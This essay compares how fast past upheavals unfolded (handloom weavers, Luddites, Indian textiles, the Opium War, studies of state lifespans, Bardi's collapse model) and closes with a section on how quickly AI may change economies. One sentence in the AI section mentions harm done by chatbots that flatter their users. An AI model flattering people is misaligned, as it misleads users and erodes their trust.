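It took 47 years from Cartwright's patent for power looms to produce more than half of Britain's cotton cloth, and 60 years for them to produce 95 per cent. But weavers' pay collapsed long before most of their jobs disappeared. By 1830 it had fallen back to about 6 shillings a week, which bought less than it had in 1770 because food was more expensive.

Handloom weavers' average pay fell from 21 shillings in 1802 to 14 shillings in 1809, according to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*. Power looms can't have caused this fall, though that source attributes it to them, because they still wove only about 1 per cent of the cloth in 1812. The war with Napoleon had disrupted exports, and plain weaving was easy enough to learn that newcomers kept joining the trade. There were more handloom weavers in 1820 than ever before. When power looms then spread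 quickly and the price of cloth fell, a very large number of weavers had to accept lower pay or find other work.

Bootmakers had a much easier time when their trade mechanised later in the century. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study based on English census records from 1851 to 1911. About 152,000 traditional bootmaking jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, because the old trade shrank mainly as young men stopped joining it.

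Speed probably explains much of the difference. Suppose people in a trade work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. If nobody new joins, about a quarter retire in ten years, so the trade can shrink by a quarter without anyone losing a job. Between 1835 and 1845, the number of handloom weavers fell by 68 per cent. Many must have had to leave the trade mid-career.

### Did workers share the gains?

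The economist David Ricardo at first thought that machinery helped everyone by making goods cheaper, but in 1821 he wrote that it could hurt workers. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that he was influenced by seeing the effects of power looms while serving on a parliamentary committee on poor relief.

The best-known evidence for Ricardo's later view comes from *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), which economists now often cite in debates about AI and jobs. Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the sixty years after 1840, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

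If wages grow more slowly than output per worker, workers' share of national income must fall. Suppose that share starts at 60 per cent. If output per worker then rises from 100 to 146 and wages rise from 100 to 112, the share falls to 60 × 112/146, or 46 per cent.

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new technology needed mills, machines and houses for workers who moved to the towns, and businesses could not easily substitute extra labour for these. Suppose a town has 80 looms, each needing one weaver, and 100 people who want the work. The 100 compete for jobs, so wages stay low and the mill owners keep most of the gains. If the owners reinvest their profits until the town has 110 looms, they have to compete for weavers and wages rise.

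In Allen's figures, the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century, capital had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise with output.

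Other economists measure wages differently. The table shows estimates of how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840.

| Whose estimate | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts recalculated Allen's figure for output per worker and found it should be 39 per cent, not 46. If Clark is right about wages, workers did at least as well as the economy. Allen rejects Clark's figures, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them to Feinstein's.

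Crafts's main objection is about prices. If the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change, a weaver who earns 10 shillings a week and spends most of it on bread is hardly better off. But the employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the same wage, so the employer hasn't kept the gain either. The gain has gone to the people who buy the cloth, and many buyers of British cloth were abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the amount of imports that Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by more than 40 per cent.

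Crafts calculates workers' share of national income by comparing wages with the prices of everything Britain produced, not just with the cost of living. On this measure the share was 56 per cent in 1800 and 59 per cent in 1840, so it did not fall. The share going to profits grew from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent.

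Crafts has the better argument about income shares, because he could use annual estimates of output and prices that did not exist when Allen wrote. But even in his figures, workers' real earnings rose by less than 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820. War, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, kept food expensive. Allen dismisses these as incidental because his model fits the wage record without them, but that doesn't rule them out.

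National averages also hide what happened to particular trades. In Lancashire, building labourers' pay rose steadily while handloom weavers' pay collapsed, and by the middle of the century the labourers earned three or four times as much as the weavers. Wage figures leave out people without work, so *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) argues that historians of living standards must take account of the spinners' unemployment.

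### How the political order survived

Weavers first asked Parliament for help. In 1807 more than 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons rejected the idea the following year.

Others turned to violence. On 11 March 1811, according to an account quoted in Mind Matters (2019), troops in Nottingham broke up a crowd demanding more work and better wages. Protesters then began smashing the frames used to knit stockings. They claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, so people called them Luddites. The attacks spread to Yorkshire, where protesters broke machines for finishing woollen cloth, and to Lancashire, where they broke power looms. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. When farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in 1830, the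 authorities hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

Repression stopped the riots, while poor relief kept people alive. Under the Poor Law, each English parish had to support its own poor, and many topped up low wages when bread was expensive. Spending on relief in England and Wales rose from about £2 million a year in the mid-1780s to nearly £8 million in 1818, though prices had risen too. Allen points out that relief also paid men to stay in the countryside. In 1834 Parliament made relief much harsher and tried to confine it to workhouses.

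In 1820 and 1821 the government helped about 3,000 people from the weaving districts around Glasgow to settle in Canada. Millions of Britons later moved to North America and Australasia, but mostly after 1850, when few handloom weavers were left.

Legal and political reforms also came too late for most handloom weavers. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors, and an act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Neither law applied to weavers working at home. The Reform Act of 1832 gave Manchester two seats in Parliament, but only about one man in five could vote. In 1842 the Chartists, a working-class movement for the vote, presented a petition with more than three million signatures, and the Commons rejected it. Many working men in the towns gained the vote in 1867, but by then power looms had been weaving practically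 all of Britain's cotton cloth for years.

These reforms may have reconciled later factory workers to the political order, but they don't explain why it survived the 1810s and 1820s. The timing of the job losses probably helped, because machines ruined one trade at a time and the people who lost their livelihoods were never a majority. Hand spinners lost their work while weavers were prospering from the cheap yarn, so weavers had little reason to join their protests. By the time weavers were in trouble, many other trades were growing. Crafts cites estimates that the lower middle class grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, while workers remained at about 61 per cent.

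### Cheap cloth in India

In the early eighteenth century, India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth. Its weavers sold so much in Britain that Parliament banned most printed Indian cottons to protect British producers. In the 1760s, weavers in both countries used similar looms, but Indian wages were much lower.

Machines destroyed that advantage. Suppose an Indian spinner earns a fifth as much as an English one. Her yarn is cheaper if the English spinner spins less than five times as much yarn in a day. If a machine lets the English spinner spin fifty times as much, the English yarn is cheaper unless the machine is very expensive.

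Indian cloth producers first lost customers abroad and then many at home. British manufacturers sold about 1 million yards of cotton cloth to India in 1814, 51 million in 1830 and nearly a billion in 1870. The population of Dhaka, famous for its fine muslin, fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 or 40,000, according to rough figures a British official gave Parliament in 1840.

Historians disagree about how much of this decline British machines caused. Some think Indian textiles were already declining in the late eighteenth century, because the break-up of the Mughal Empire and bad harvests had made food and labour more expensive. British rule made the decline worse. The East India Company, a British trading company that governed much of India, used its power to hold down what it paid Bengal's weavers. Britain sometimes charged duties of over 60 per cent on Indian cloth, while British cloth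 entered India at low duties. An independent Indian government could have taxed the imports, as the United States did.

Hand spinning almost disappeared in India, but many weavers survived by using cheap factory yarn, as British weavers had done in the 1790s. Low wages kept their cloth competitive for much longer than in Britain. In 1942 an Indian government committee was still reporting on handlooms as well as mills. Allen cites the committee's standard working day of nine hours as some support for his assumption that British handloom weavers had worked nine and a half.

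### Steamships in China

The new technology arrived in Qing China on warships. British merchants were illegally selling large quantities of opium there. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it, and Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade.

Most of the fleet used sails, but a few ships were steamers. The most famous, the Nemesis, had an iron hull and could steam up shallow rivers against the wind and current. Its engines produced about 120 horsepower, less than a thousandth of Britain's total steam power in 1830. Steam had barely affected British productivity by then, but a few steamers could tow warships to places that Chinese commanders had thought safe. In January 1841 the Nemesis helped to destroy a squadron of war junks near Canton, now Guangzhou, and the British reported no deaths in the battle.

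In July 1842 the British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze. This let them stop much of the grain going north to Beijing, and the Qing government made peace within weeks. Britain had used about 20,000 soldiers and sailors, many of them Indian, against an empire of roughly 400 million people. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

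The Qing lost partly because the British had better ships and guns, but also because the Qing army was scattered across the empire and officials often sent the emperor false reports of victory. Unlike the Spaniards in Mexico, the British did not try to take over the government. The court treated the war as trouble on the coast and did not start building modern arsenals and shipyards until the 1860s. By then it had lost a second war to Britain and France, and a civil war that began in 1850 had killed perhaps 20 million people. The dynasty kept the throne until 1912, seventy years after the British reached Zhenjiang.

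## What the cases and studies of many states show about speed

The Qing dynasty kept its throne for decades after the British defeated it, while Pizarro's men captured the Inca emperor in one afternoon. Examples this different can support either Smith or Seneca, so several researchers have compiled long lists of empires and states to see what usually happens. The lists are fairly informative about how long states last, but much less so about how long they take to fall.

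### The argument for expecting slow decline

The blogger Ollie Base has argued that slow decline should be the starting assumption about any future catastrophe. He was answering writers who expect new technology to cause human extinction within days or even seconds. For each empire on his list, he measured the time from its last flourishing period to the earliest and latest dates that scholars might give for its end, which gave him a low and a high estimate of how long the decline took. He found that few of the empires declined quickly.

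He found the same for species. In each of the five great mass extinctions, at least 70 per cent of species died out. The quickest took perhaps a few thousand years and the slowest about 30 million. Base concludes that anyone who expects a collapse within days, weeks or months needs strong evidence for it.

He makes this argument with low confidence and lists several weaknesses in it. Scholars often disagree about when a civilisation stopped flourishing, or whether it ended at all. Fossils are too sparse to show a species disappearing within a few years. A mass extinction can also last a long time even if each species in it dies out quickly.

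A more basic problem is that his measure, the time from an empire's last good years to its end, includes both the build-up of pressure and the breakdown. In the imaginary valley kingdom with the neglected canal, Base's method would give a decline of about eighty years, although the king lost power in less than one. His evidence therefore supports a long build-up much better than a slow breakdown.

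Base also noticed that declines seem to have become faster over time. He suggests this is because states now interact more, faster economic growth lets challengers rise sooner, and armies move more quickly. Better records could explain some of the trend. Historians know the day Gorbachev resigned, but the end of a Bronze Age kingdom may be uncertain by decades, which raises the upper estimate of how long its decline took.

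Lifespans show no such trend. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured how long large states stayed above half of their peak area and found a median of 130 years, which had not changed in 5,000 years. Both findings could be true, because an empire could stay large as long as its predecessors did and then fall faster.

Several readers objected that Base had chosen the wrong reference class. The Romans had no nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, and nobody could destroy a whole city in an instant before 1945. One reader added that people usually adapt to slow disasters, so the disasters that could kill everyone are mostly fast ones. Another pointed out that populations of whales, elephants and rhinoceroses fell steeply after humans arrived or hunters got better equipment.

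These are good reasons not to use the fall of ancient empires to predict the speed of a nuclear war. But they show only that very fast catastrophes have become possible, not that they are likely. Base had said that the reference class was the most likely flaw in his argument, and he accepted much of the criticism.

### The yearly risk that a state ends

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study deaths, lets historians ask whether old states are more fragile than young ones. It estimates the hazard rate, a state's yearly risk of ending, at each age.

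Suppose 1,000 states each have a constant hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year. About five of them end in the first year, and the same percentage of the remaining states end in each later year. The average lifespan is 200 years (1 / 0.005), but half of the states are gone after about 138 years (ln 2 / 0.005). The average is higher than the halfway point because a few states last for many centuries. With a constant rate, a state that has lasted 300 years is as likely to survive the next year as a new one.

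People can easily mistake a risk this low for safety. Taagepera recalls that in 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll assumed there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union. Naroll had studied history's great empires, and he saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink or break up.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed 324 premodern states from five millennia. It found that the risk that a state would end rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Washington State University, whose archaeologist Tim Kohler took part in the study, the pattern was similar in Europe, in the early civilisations of the Americas and among Chinese dynasties.

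The table compares two imaginary groups of states. In the first, the yearly risk is always 0.5 per cent. In the second, it starts at 0.1 per cent, climbs evenly to 0.9 per cent over two hundred years and then stays there.

| Years after founding | Still standing with a constant risk | Still standing with a rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 74% |
| 200 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 22% | 15% |
| 500 | 8% | 2% |

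States that age in this way do better than the others when young and worse when old, but they age much more slowly than people do. An adult's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. If a state's risk rose that fast, it would go from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent in roughly sixty years, and no state could last a millennium.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several causes of ageing, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that let elites extract wealth. A diagram in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a news release about the study, illustrates their idea that a moderate shock from which a young state recovers can tip an old one into a change that keeps itself going. Kohler said in the release that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers whose effect depends on what is happening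 inside the society.

A computer model shows how such pressure could build up for generations. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates the farming states of Europe, Asia and North Africa between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Each state has farmers and a small class of warriors who live off them. While the state is conquering land, the number of warriors it can support grows. Once mountains, deserts or strong rivals stop its expansion, that number is fixed, but the warriors go on having children. When warriors in any region reach 85 per cent of the number it can support, the model splits the state into two factions that fight a civil war.

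In Bennett's model, population can grow by at most 1.35 per cent a year, and growth slows as the limit approaches. If the warriors were at half their limit when expansion stopped, and no wars or migration reduced their numbers, they would take about 130 years to reach 85 per cent of it, the threshold at which the state immediately splits. This roughly fits the two centuries in Scheffer's data, but Bennett chose the threshold himself, so the match is only suggestive.

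### Do states really age?

Other studies find no ageing. Arbesman (2011) examined 41 ancient empires, which lasted about 220 years on average, and found that a constant risk of ending described their lifespans reasonably well. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, did the same for 168 empires. They lasted 298 years on average, and half had ended within 210 years. A constant risk with that average would be about a third of 1 per cent a year, and half the empires would be expected to end within 207 years.

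Neither result rules out ageing. Arbesman found that two curves more flexible than the constant risk fitted his empires better, but he preferred the constant risk because it was simpler. Ciliberti's statistical test found no clear departure from a constant risk, but he points out that this doesn't prove the risk was constant. He also took the average lifespan from the same data he tested, which makes a fit look better than it is.

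The studies may also count a state's age from different points. The average empire in Ciliberti's data had already reached two-thirds of its maximum size by its founding date, and his model implies that it had been growing for about thirty years before then. If new states are unusually safe, a list that skips their early decades will miss some of the rise in risk. But a thirty-year gap can't account for a rise that lasted two centuries in Scheffer's data.

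The rise in risk with age could be partly an illusion. A kingdom that lasted eight years left fewer records than one that lasted eighty, so historians are less likely to list it. Suppose ten of every 100 new states end within a decade, and historians miss six of those ten. The risk in that decade then appears to be 4 in 94, or about 4 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. The risk at later ages looks higher by comparison.

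The risk could also level off because some states, such as the eastern Roman Empire, have better defences than others. Weaker states tend to end first, so those that reach 300 years are mostly strong. Their average risk could stay level even if each was slowly becoming more fragile.

Scheffer and colleagues have the larger list of states, and their finding that states age is plausible but not settled. The studies agree that very old states are not doomed as very old people are. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, went too far when he said in the news releases that "all societies will age and become vulnerable", because the study measured the end of states, and a society can outlive its state. Chinese society, for example, outlived all of its dynasties, which rarely lasted more than 300 years.

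### Lifespans and the length of the fall

A state's lifespan doesn't show how long its fall took. Suppose two kingdoms both began in 1000 and ended in 1200. One lost a province every decade for its last eighty years, and the other was at its largest when an enemy captured its capital in a week. In a survival analysis they are identical, because each lasted 200 years.

Ciliberti estimated each empire's size over time by counting how many of today's countries it included. The average empire grew for the first 80 per cent of its life and then shrank, but it was still close to its average size when it ended. Empires that lasted less than three centuries, which made up more than half of the list, showed no visible contraction before they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank considerably.

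This suggests that many empires ended abruptly, although the method exaggerates how many. An empire's recorded size has to drop to zero in the year historians choose as its end, even if its real control had faded decades earlier. Size is also measured in modern countries, which are very large units. A Chinese dynasty that had lost half of China might still count as holding one country, so a long decline could be missing from the data.

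Lifespans also depend on the date chosen for a state's end. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Taagepera counts successive regimes on much the same territory as one state if the gap between them is short compared with the life of the first. By his rule, today's Russia is the same state as the Muscovy of the tsars, so the Soviet collapse counts only as a contraction.

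The choice of dates can decide the argument about how fast Rome declined. If the decline began with the plague of 165, it lasted 311 years if it ended in 476 and 1,288 years if it ended in 1453. Base could use either figure, and Seneca could use the 37 years from the loss of Carthage to 476, without getting any of the dates wrong.

Estimates of how long empires last also depend on which states are included. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter in the 2024 book *More People, Fewer States*, reports that the largest empires typically stay above half of their maximum size for 180 years, but the figure drops to 100 years when lesser states are included. Lists of famous collapses are even more selective, because sudden falls make better stories than gradual ones.

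### Bardi's model of slow growth and fast ruin

The chemist Ugo Bardi named the "Seneca effect" after Seneca's remark that growth is slow and ruin rapid. In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) tried to explain the effect with a simple mathematical model, based partly on Tainter's theory that added complexity brings less and less benefit.

The simplest version has two quantities, a stock of natural resources and an economy that uses them. Production depends on the size of both. While resources are plentiful, the economy grows and extracts more each year. As they run out, production falls and the economy shrinks. Bardi and colleagues report that production rises and falls at about the same speed, so this version doesn't produce Seneca's pattern.

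They then add pollution and bureaucracy, which stands for everyone who does not produce goods, including soldiers, courtiers and priests. The economy now loses wealth to its bureaucracy just as its resources are running out, and in most runs of the model the economy shrinks faster than it grew.

In an invented example, a young economy takes in 10 units a year from its mines, loses 5 to wear and tear, and spends 3 on officials and soldiers, so it grows by 2 units a year. Two centuries later, it takes in only 6 units from the mines, still loses 5 to wear and tear, and spends 7 on officials and soldiers. It now shrinks by 6 units a year, three times as fast as it once grew.

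Cutting the bureaucracy doesn't restore the earlier prosperity, because the mines are still poorer than before. If the government in the example cut spending on officials and soldiers to the original 3 units, the economy would still shrink by 2 units a year.

The evidence for the model is thin. Bardi and colleagues compare it with data on the Roman state's income and the size of its army, on American whaling between 1820 and 1880, and on Japanese fishing between 1962 and 2000. Only the Roman data describe a society. The graphs plot output against the size of the army or the fishing effort rather than against time, so they can show that output didn't recover when the effort shrank, but not whether it fell faster than it rose.

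Other data on complexity would be hard to find. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), another attempt to model Tainter's theory, says there is little evidence of how societal complexity changes over time.

The model also assumes that the main resource renews itself slowly or not at all. That fits mines better than farms, and most premodern states depended mainly on farms. Rome's silver mines declined, but plague may explain that at least as well as exhausted ore, and Bardi and colleagues accept that the evidence doesn't prove depletion. The western Roman state also survived for three centuries after the mines declined.

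Some states did grow slowly and fall quickly, as Seneca described, but this can happen without the resource depletion in Bardi's model. The Aztec and Inca empires each took about a century to build, and the Spaniards overthrew the rulers of each within about two years. Neither empire had run out of resources. The Soviet Union still had plenty of oil when it broke up, although the price of oil had fallen.

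### The seven cases compared

The table gives rough lengths for the build-up, breakdown and recovery in each historical case. Where parts of a society failed at different speeds, the table gives the clearest examples. Somalia represents the fragile states because its government broke down most completely.

| Case | Build-up | Breakdown | Recovery | What failed | What survived | Outside help or enemy |
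|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Rome | About 140 years from the first Sassanian wars | 37 to 100 years | The western state never returned; British potters regained the wheel after almost 300 years | The state and cheap, well-made goods | Much of farming, the Church, some family customs | Goths, Vandals and others seized provinces |
| Somalia | About two decades of Barre's rule | About three years | Still incomplete twenty years later | Government, army, public schools | The legal state, clan justice, trade | Recognition, aid and money from relatives abroad |
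| Bronze Age palaces | Decades of drying in Anatolia | Up to 30 years for the Hittites, about 50 for the region | 200 years in Assyria; 400 for writing in Greece | Palaces and the Hittite Empire | Villages, Carchemish, Phoenician ports | Raiders; trading partners in trouble too |
| Mexico and Peru | A few years of civil war in Peru | Two years in Mexico, about one in Peru | The empires never returned | Imperial rule, then most of the population | Local lords and town government | Spanish invaders with local allies |
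| Soviet Union | About 30 years of slowing growth | Three years | 16 years for Russian output | The union, party rule, central planning | Internal borders, ministries, nuclear command | No invader; quick recognition of the new states |
| Plague and bombing | None needed | Months for a city | About 200 years after plague; 15 to 20 after bombing in Japan | People or buildings | Governments, skills, farmland | Plague hit rivals too; Japan had American aid |
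| Britain's hand weavers | 35 years from the first power loom patent | About 25 years | The trade never returned; wages elsewhere grew faster after 1840 | A way of earning a living | Parliament and the wider economy | Foreign customers; places to emigrate to |

Most of the breakdowns took less than fifty years, and several took less than five. The build-up to them ranged from nothing to more than a century. Base's starting assumption is therefore reasonable for the build-up, but the cases give little support for expecting a slow breakdown.

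Recovery from a fast breakdown could also be quick or slow, depending on what survived. Japan's bombed cities recovered within twenty years, while Greece went without writing for four centuries.

### What slowed decline

Loose links between regions protected ordinary life at Carchemish, and in European villages during the Black Death, but they can also make a central state collapse faster. The towns under Tenochtitlan had kept their own lords, who could change sides as soon as Cortés seemed likely to win. The Soviet republics had their own governments and borders, which made it easier to leave the union and to keep functioning afterwards.

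Skills that survived mostly affected recovery, as in Japan and Vietnam. But a skill lasts only while someone can make a living from it or teach it, so it can vanish without a catastrophe killing the people who have it. Britain lost the potter's wheel this way.

Rulers and employers also had to keep people alive and at work, because they needed taxes, soldiers and labour. The Spaniards left local lords in place to collect tribute, and English landlords paid reapers more than the law allowed because reapers were scarce. Being needed gave people only limited protection. The Spaniards needed Indigenous workers, yet forced labour made the epidemics deadlier, and Britain's hand spinners lost most of their bargaining power when machines replaced them.

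International recognition kept states such as Somalia in existence when their governments had lost control. It helped the people living there much less, and it did not prevent Somalia's famine.

### What sped it up

Tight coupling turned one failure into several in Rome's tax system, the palace at Pylos and the Inca chain of command. Each arrangement had worked well while its central part was safe.

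Hidden discontent made some governments look stronger than they were, as in Eastern Europe before 1989. Such discontent probably does little to weaken a state visibly until it becomes public. It could therefore have caused the abrupt ends in Ciliberti's data, but we can't tell from dates alone whether it did.

An outside force with new capabilities could speed up a breakdown even more, as the Spaniards did in Mexico and Peru. Similarly, whale and elephant populations fell steeply because hunters' equipment improved faster than the animals could adapt. But the outsiders' aims mattered as much as their capabilities. Britain's steamers could reach the Grand Canal, yet the British wanted trade and left the Qing on the throne.

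These explanations fit the cases partly because historians already knew how each case ended. With four causes that slowed decline, three that sped it up, and only seven cases, some combination of causes could explain almost any result. The cases were also chosen to include both fast and slow change, so their proportions don't show how common fast collapse is. In a proper test, researchers would score hundreds of states on coupling, discontent and the other causes before looking at how quickly they fell. Scheffer's 324 states would be a good place to start, but the researchers would first have to agree on when each fall began.

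## How fast AI is changing economies

In 2026 AI systems improved much faster than businesses adopted them. Whether an AI upheaval would take years or generations depends largely on which of these speeds limits economic change. If adoption is the limit, AI may spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. If AI can speed up its own development and help firms adopt it, the change could come much sooner.

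### Why adoption may take decades

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform economies. They expect AI to have its effects over decades, even if the technology keeps improving quickly.

They divide the process into four steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies build products with it, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People then learn to use the products. Finally, organisations change how they work, and governments may have to change the law. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that, on this view, researchers learn from how people use AI, so slow adoption can hold back invention too.

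Suppose an insurer wants AI to assess its claims. Researchers need one year to develop a good enough model, and a software company then needs two more to build a reliable product. The insurer's staff take another three years to learn to use it well, and the insurer then takes six more to reorganise its departments and satisfy its regulator. If better AI cut the first step from a year to a day, the whole process would still take about 11 years instead of 12.

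Factory electrification is the usual precedent. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. That meant redesigning the whole factory. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* estimates that electric motors took about fifty years to transform production.

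Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delays with AI. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. They also mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

The ChatGPT example partly counts against them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the thinking model automatically, and use of it rose sharply without users having to learn anything. An insurer can also try an AI product for the price of a subscription, without rebuilding as a factory owner had to, and a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start. But none of this speeds up regulators, so the precedent probably fits hospitals and power stations better than software companies.

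The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They rely on better defences against such attacks rather than on slow adoption.

### Harm from slow change

Slow adoption can still hurt people for a long time. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison with earlier technologies but argues that farming and industry both harmed most of the people they first affected. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than foragers, and the essay estimates that these harms lasted about ten thousand years. Industrial towns had high death rates, especially among children, for a period the essay puts at nearer a hundred years. If the harmful periods kept shortening at this rate, AI might bring one terrible year.

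Two cases can't establish a trend, and the author admits the sample is tiny. The essay also claims over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. That is far too high, since the industries that machines had transformed employed less than a seventh of workers even in 1851. The ruin of the handloom weavers and the long lag in British wages are better evidence that a technology can spread slowly and still do great damage.

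Vaccines and modern sanitation helped people almost immediately. The author suggests that technologies which directly improve people's lives tend to do good from the start, while those that increase production or help groups coordinate benefit the powerful first. AI could do both, for example by improving medical diagnosis and by letting employers replace staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this, because they don't claim that a normal technology is harmless or predictable. They point out that most observers didn't foresee the spread of AI companions or some of the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users. They argue that change will be slow, which would at least give governments more time to respond.

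### The case for explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, considers the possibility of explosive growth, which he defines as the world economy growing by 30 per cent a year, about ten times the average rate since 1900. He notes that the electrification of Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the historical pace.

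Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, according to the full report, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published. Over a century, growth at that rate multiplies income by 1.02^100, or about 7.2. At 30 per cent a year, the same increase takes ln(7.2) / ln(1.3), or about seven and a half years. A child could start school in an economy like that of 1926 and leave primary school in one like that of 2026. (This assumes a steady population, since Davidson's 30 per cent refers to total output.)

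Davidson first argues that growth has sped up before. Ten thousand years ago the world economy took roughly 3,000 years to double, and now it takes 20 to 30 years. Economists living a thousand years ago would probably have thought modern growth impossible.

His second argument explains why growth sped up. For most of history, new ideas let people grow more food, so the population rose, and a larger population had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier. This broke the loop, and growth in those countries has been fairly steady since. AI could restart the loop. If AI systems could do research as well as people, their ideas would lead to better computers and more wealth, which would pay for more AI systems.

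The evidence for this loop is suggestive but thin. Davidson cites a study of five regions, isolated from one another, that ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. The chance of a match by luck is 1 in 120, but more good farmland could have given a region both more people and better technology. Many economists instead attribute the acceleration to a single change around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect another.

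The third argument comes from standard models of growth. In the Solow model, doubling the buildings and machines raises output by only 26 per cent, because the number of workers stays the same. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines would double output. The owners could then reinvest the proceeds in more machines.

Davidson thought AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing explosive growth this century. He multiplied two estimates, a chance of more than 30 per cent that human-level AI would arrive in time and a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth would follow if it did. The first estimate is out of date because he published it before ChatGPT existed. The second depends on how economies work and is still in dispute.

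The main objection is that people could remain a bottleneck. Suppose redesigning a factory takes 100 weeks, 90 for planning and programming and 10 for safety inspections that only people may do. If AI does the planning and programming a hundred times faster, the job takes 10.9 weeks, and even a much better AI could not bring it below 10. For a whole economy to speed up tenfold, the work that still has to be done by people could account for no more than a tenth of the time that things take now.

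Davidson accepts that people could hold back growth in this way. His argument therefore requires AI that can replace workers in most jobs, including the work of starting businesses and upgrading factories. AI that capable could also automate part of its own adoption. For example, it could rewrite an insurer's old software and train its staff, or run a rival insurer with hardly any staff. It would have more trouble shortening a five-year medical trial or persuading a town to accept a power station.

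*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about how fast firms can change. The better question for Narayanan and Kapoor is whether the delays they describe would remain once AI could do the work of reorganising firms.

### Fast and slow measures in 2026

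METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a system completes half of the time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours when it came out in August 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026.

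The exact figure is uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks are also software problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI that completes such a task half the time might be very useful to a programmer, who can test the result and try again, but a hospital couldn't let it prescribe drugs.

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide. But that figure counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as someone who uses AI all day. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that in 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has surely grown since, but the 2024 figures show how widespread use can have little economic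 effect. If AI doubled what people produced during 3.5 per cent of their hours, total output would rise by only 3.5 per cent.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using it by about 2031, but this is a weak forecast because adoption often speeds up after a slow start. The share also counts a small shop and a large bank equally, and doesn't show how much either uses AI.

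The growth rates of these measures are hard to compare directly because a time horizon can keep doubling, while the share of firms using AI can't go above 100 per cent. Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, that share would have risen less than fivefold.

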